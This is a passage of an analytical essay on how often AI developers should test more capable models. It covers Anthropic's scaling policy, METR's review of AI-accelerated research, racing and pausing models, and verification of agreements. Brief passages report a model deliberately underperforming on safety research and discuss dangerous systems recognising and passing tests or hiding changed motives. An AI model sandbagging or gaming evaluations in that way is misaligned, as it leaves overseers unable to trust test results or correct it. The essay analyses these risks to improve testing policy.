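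Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It must then make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall safety. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise applies if it is in a close race with a careless rival, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

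This is a large change from 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The first version also barred Anthropic from using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse to release one of its own. Anthropic could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe, but only after consulting governments.

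thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is a reasonable defence of being open about the change. But it doesn't answer the complaint about reliance, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors make pausing expensive.

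### How far a model moves between tests

The length of an interval says little unless we know how fast models are improving. One way to measure this is METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every D months, then over an interval of t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/D).

With the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, this gives a growth factor of about 3.2 over six months and 1.2 over 30 days. The table compares this with the trend since 2019, which has a doubling time of about 196 days.

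| Interval between tests | Growth when the horizon doubles every 196 days | Growth when it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |

At the faster pace, a developer would have to test about every 3.4 months to keep the growth between tests as small as it used to be over six months.

Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more compute and threefold from better efficiency. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months at the baseline rate. At double the rate it takes less than four months, and effective compute grows ninefold in six months, which would exceed the whole safety margin of 2023. A calendar trigger therefore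 has to be shortened when progress speeds up, whereas a compute trigger adjusts automatically.

These ratios are only a rough guide to the size of an enhancement step. The time horizon mostly reflects software tasks with checkable answers, whereas Bostrom's precaution depends on how well the examiners can still understand the agent. A model whose horizon has tripled may be no better at deceiving them, or much better. Tripling from one hour to three may also be a very different change from tripling from 20 hours to 60.

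Capabilities can also grow unevenly. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the preview version of Mythos as a jump of that size. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI. A six-month average would hide such a jump, and a calendar rule alone would not require a test right after it.

Motives can also change without any large gain in ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began to do less than its best on safety research during a single stage of its training. The size of an ability gain doesn't predict such a fault, which is a reason to test after any important change in training, however little the time horizon has grown.

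### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic also has an automated research threshold, which concerns AI systems that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up their work. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall abilities improve, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen before AI contributed significantly. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress also depends on other things. Anthropic has revised the definition more than once and says it has been difficult to make measurable.

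METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

From August to October, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

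Much of the evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

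A rate of progress is a change in score divided by time, so the distortion that Zhu found in combined benchmark scores can affect it too. The confidence interval also extends well above and below two, so the index alone is not enough to establish whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at exactly two.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from the public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. They also show how much can happen between reports, since Anthropic finished training all three in less time than the longest interval its policy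 allows.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although it thinks other factors probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. These estimates are weak evidence for the same reasons as the earlier survey. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

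Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details would have risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He may be right, but people outside the company therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR was free, though, to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them.

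### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had put the research speed-up below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

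METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. So the dispute was about whether they had crossed it. Anthropic had set the threshold, measured its own progress against it and decided how to describe the result.

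On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows this. Including expectations is useful in a warning rule because a developer that waits for a clear observation may already have trained the next model.

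Under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as highly capable. If a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must have at least one outside expert review the full report. The promises about competitors also refer to highly capable models. How they apply is less clear when Anthropic has met the threshold because of what it expects, since the model that the warning is about may not exist yet.

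Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and investment in its organisation.

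The two companies may be progressing at different rates, but they also used different indexes, so the comparison is only approximate. DeepMind's position has also become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. If estimates of a company's rate of progress depend on who measures it and which models they include, a fixed testing interval should be short enough for the faster estimate.

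### Two public rules

Governments also have to decide when developers should test a model. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

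The government has at most 30 days and may have less. Even 30 days would be too short to reveal a fault that appears only after months of use, however many copies of the model the examiners ran. The period is also tied to release, so the examiners have no set time to test a model that a developer uses only internally. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not judge how well the government used its access.

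The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) deals more directly with the size of a step. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories choose their own trigger points for lighter tests during development, such as elapsed time or training compute, and must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They normally also need independent outside evaluators, except for a risk on which the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

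To qualify, a new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to occur. It must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that is likely to increase the risk. The exemption therefore applies when the new model is barely enhanced relative to the reference model, which is when earlier test results are most likely to carry over. The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment. Like Bostrom's panel of original emulations, this requirement makes it harder for small changes to add up to a large one unnoticed.

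Even so, a much more capable model could qualify if both models scored near the benchmarks' ceiling. A new model whose motives had changed could also qualify if nobody had found the change, because a developer can only account for differences it knows about.

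## What slow testing costs: a model of racing and a model of pausing

Testing takes time, so a developer with a close rival may lose the race by testing. Bostrom noted this disadvantage in 2014. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled how much safety rival teams would give up to be first, assuming that the first true AI would be extremely powerful. Waiting can do harm even without a rival, because people keep dying of causes other than AI in the meantime. Bostrom tried to quantify this harm in 2026.

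### How much safety teams give up to win

In the racing model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

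A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that abandons all safety gains one point while abilities differ by up to ten, so doing so will rarely change the result.

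Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se to it. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

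ε × se/µ = ε/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams are completely safe. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With two teams and e = µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases. If both teams chose complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5, but a team that chose it alone would win only one race in eight.

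The result changes if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team can then afford to be careful and a weak one cannot. The safety level becomes c/(en − e + 1), and as long as µ is below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − nµ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses safety s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be 60% safe. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 30%, so winning would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to try. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is no greater than e.

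The table gives the chance of disaster in four races, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of ability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a greater role for ability. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but not when teams know only their own capability and ability matters a great deal. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take chances and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

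In this model, the race is always safest when developers know neither their own position nor their rivals'. Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that state, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now publish benchmark scores for each new AI model, so they know far more about where they and their rivals stand.

### Which assumptions matter most

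In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also considers less decisive races, in which a small lead only improves a state's chance of winning. It finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. The paper finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, where even a small lead makes winning very likely.

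Safety may also slow teams less than the model assumes. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant suggests that teams will need some kinds of safety just to make an AI that works in the real world. This is plausible for faults that users notice, such as ignoring instructions, but less so for a hidden change of motive, which might not affect the product until it was too late.

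In the model, each team also knows its own s exactly. No developer knows this about an AI more capable than any on which it has validated its tests. A team that cuts its testing makes its AI more dangerous and learns less about how dangerous the AI is, so the team may believe it has given up very little. The model is therefore useful for explaining how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still choose a high risk of one, but the percentages in the table are not forecasts.

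### When a careful project should hurry

The racing model leaves out the steps in which a project might test an enhanced mind. The following example adds them. Its numbers are assumed, and it does not come from any of the works discussed here.

In the earlier illustration of step size, a project that took ten steps had a total risk of 4%, and one that took a single step had a risk of 20.2%. Suppose that a careful project plans ten steps while its rival plans one. If p is the chance that the rival wins, the overall risk is

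(1 − p) × own risk + p × rival's risk.

If the careful project has a 50% chance of losing, the overall risk is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20.2%, or 12.1%. Using four steps would raise the project's own risk from 4% to 5.8% but shorten its testing from five years to two. If that lowered its chance of losing to 20%, the overall risk would fall to about 8.7%, even though the project was less careful.

The chances of losing are assumed, and different values can reverse the result. Four steps are better than ten only if they bring the chance of losing below about 44%. They are worse if the rival's risk is under about 9%, because then it matters less who wins. The rival may also see the careful project speeding up and cut corners in response. If that raised the rival's own risk above 37%, going from ten steps to four would increase the overall risk.

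Anyone using this argument has to estimate a rival's risk as well as their own. Each project will tend to think it is more careful than the other. Both could then use the same calculation to justify running fewer tests, which would make each as dangerous as its rival had estimated.

### How long waiting is worthwhile without a rival

Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside the moral status of digital minds, so his analysis would not count any emulations under test.

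About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch would kill everyone with probability x, it still raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The threshold depends on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

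That calculation compares launching now with never launching. A delay gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die while they wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or 0.07%). If the risk from AI is p₀ today and falls continuously at a rate r, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

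or zero if the result is negative. Suppose that the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Another year of waiting removes about five percentage points of risk. It costs only about 1.2 points, because 2.5% of people die in that year and half of them would have died in the launch anyway. As the risk falls, waiting gains less and costs more. The two become equal when the risk reaches about 19%, after 9.4 years.

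The next table gives the best delay for other cases. When the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
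| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Delays are longest when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, the wait is short, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little reason to wait.

Other assumptions can greatly change these answers. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching at once. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

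### A pause just before the launch

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can probe the finished system under controlled conditions. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. The risk then falls at 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for another year, 10% a year for five years and 2% a year from then on. With moderate discounting and some aversion to risk, the best pause is just under four months if today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

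By these figures, the first 1.3 years of the pause would cut the risk by 48%, more than the 41% achieved in the five years before it. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before full deployment.

This is in some tension with his 2014 advice to enhance minds in small steps. If developers move quickly by making large jumps in ability, they will reach the pause with tests last validated on much weaker systems. The pause gives them time to study the new system, but they will have less experience with slightly weaker systems.

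Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. Researchers initially think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a risk of 80% fails 80% of the time. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

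The tests improve the expected result in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. In the first scenario, they delay the average launch by just over a year and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the second, they bring the launch forward by two years and raise the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive, and adds that real tests might also guide research.

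However, he assumes that a more dangerous system fails the test more often. If researchers ran such a test at the start, one pass would lower their average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%. If dangerous systems could recognise the test and pass it, the true average would still be 50%, and researchers who trusted the test would launch too early.

### Is the choice a false one?

Several readers commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that the paper offers a false choice between superintelligence and death at the usual age. Ordinary medical research, or AI well short of superintelligence, might let people live much longer. People might also make themselves more intelligent before attempting anything so dangerous.

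Bostrom considers the case where death rates fall before the launch, and finds that longer delays would then be best. In the discussion, he agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but says that it has been slow. He adds that AI might speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence, which he takes as another reason to pause late rather than early.

This answers part of the objection. But Bostrom does not estimate how likely such progress is, and it could matter a lot. For a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a delay of 9.4 years. If medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the delay would be about 15 years, and developers would launch at a risk of 10% instead of 19%.

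Counting only existing people makes an even bigger difference. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity's survival instead of against individual deaths. Suppose those other threats amount to 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if it waits about 29 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. With the same AI risk, Bostrom's person-affecting model gives a wait of eight months.

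The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for this restriction and for leaving out most of what people want apart from their own well-being. Many people care whether humanity continues, and would not accept even a small chance of extinction in exchange for a much longer life. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

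When others made similar criticisms in the online discussion, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex view and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. That is a fair defence of the exercise, and the paper says that its analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. But a reader who gives even modest weight to future generations cannot take the delays in the table as advice.

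### Spending a lead

A careful project would have less to fear from slow testing if it were far enough ahead. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leader uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Nobody has to set up a regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In the racing model, a leader can be completely safe once its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams.

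But Bostrom says it is unclear who is currently ahead in AI, and that any lead is only a few months. If each test takes six months, as in the illustration of step size, such a lead would leave time for one test at most.

A project can use its lead safely only if it knows how large the lead is. Public benchmark scores show what rivals have released but not what they are still training. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a project that overestimates its rivals may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. A project that underestimates them may lose the race in the middle of a test. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead depends on the same information. Outsiders would also need access to the company, but not a rival's cooperation, to check that it was using the delay for testing.

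A lead may also affect how the rival behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

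If the lagging state is very hostile and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, it may deploy early because it expects to lose otherwise. It would be more cautious if it caught up, since it could then get the same performance at lower risk. If it is only moderately hostile or hopelessly far behind, it holds back, and a large lead is safer than a close race. So a lead that gives a careful project time to test may also push a capable rival to deploy recklessly.

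### When safer technology increases the danger

Stafford and colleagues show that better safety knowledge can increase the overall risk, because people may take more chances with a technology once it is safer.

In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and the weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Until one state has fully mastered the technology, what the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version each can build. If that risk is above about 20%, they leave that version unused. Between 17% and 20%, they deploy it only if they are level in the race. Below 17%, they always deploy it. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy a version they would otherwise have left unused.

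Below that point, further improvements reduce the overall risk, because the states are already deploying the technology as fast as they can. Improvements also reduce the risk more often when enmity is high. Stafford and colleagues therefore do not argue against safety research in general. They suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small advances until they have a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose it instead.

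A better test battery could have the same effect. Suppose developers refuse to deploy an enhanced agent because they cannot tell whether its motives have changed. If a new test catches half of the bad cases, they may decide the remaining risk is acceptable and deploy agents they would otherwise have kept switched off.

### Binding rivals to the same tests

An agreement could remove the disadvantage of caution by making every competitor accept the same delay. In the two-team race with e = 1 and µ = 1, where neither team knows its capability, each team's prospects would double from 0.25 to 0.5 if both chose complete safety. But either team could then do slightly better by cheating. If one secretly lowered its safety to about 82%, its prospects would rise to 0.54 and the honest team's would fall to 0.33.

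The gain from cheating is small, so inspectors would not have to catch every cheat. If both teams returned to the ordinary race once cheating was discovered, a 15% chance of being caught would be enough to remove the expected gain from this kind of cheating. Real rivals might have more to gain, and an honest team that feared a loss of this size might cheat first.

In Bostrom's example, American and Chinese projects are level when dangerous systems are close. The two sides could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle. This is comparatively simple to verify, because a large data centre is hard to hide and inspectors can see whether it is running, but the inspectors would still have to find any secret centres.

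An agreement to run the same tests would need much more intrusive checks. Inspectors would have to know which models each developer had, including those used only internally. They would have to confirm that the developer was using the version that had passed and had not trained it on the test questions. They might also need to repeat some tests themselves. Each side would worry that inspectors could pass on its technical secrets.

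Even perfect compliance with an agreement would not make the tests valid, and rivals who relied on the same flawed test would all make the same mistake. The agreement would be more useful if it also gave them time to develop better tests and share what they learned from failures.

Bostrom warns that agreements can fail in other ways. Work may move to secret programmes or to countries that refuse to join, and a short pause may become a permanent ban. Strict enforcement could also lead towards a totalitarian world government.

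Some agreements might not need an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Each side keeps its promise because it would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards of coming first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between the rivals. The states would have to judge that gap before signing, and the lagging state would have to let the leader check that it had given up the technology.
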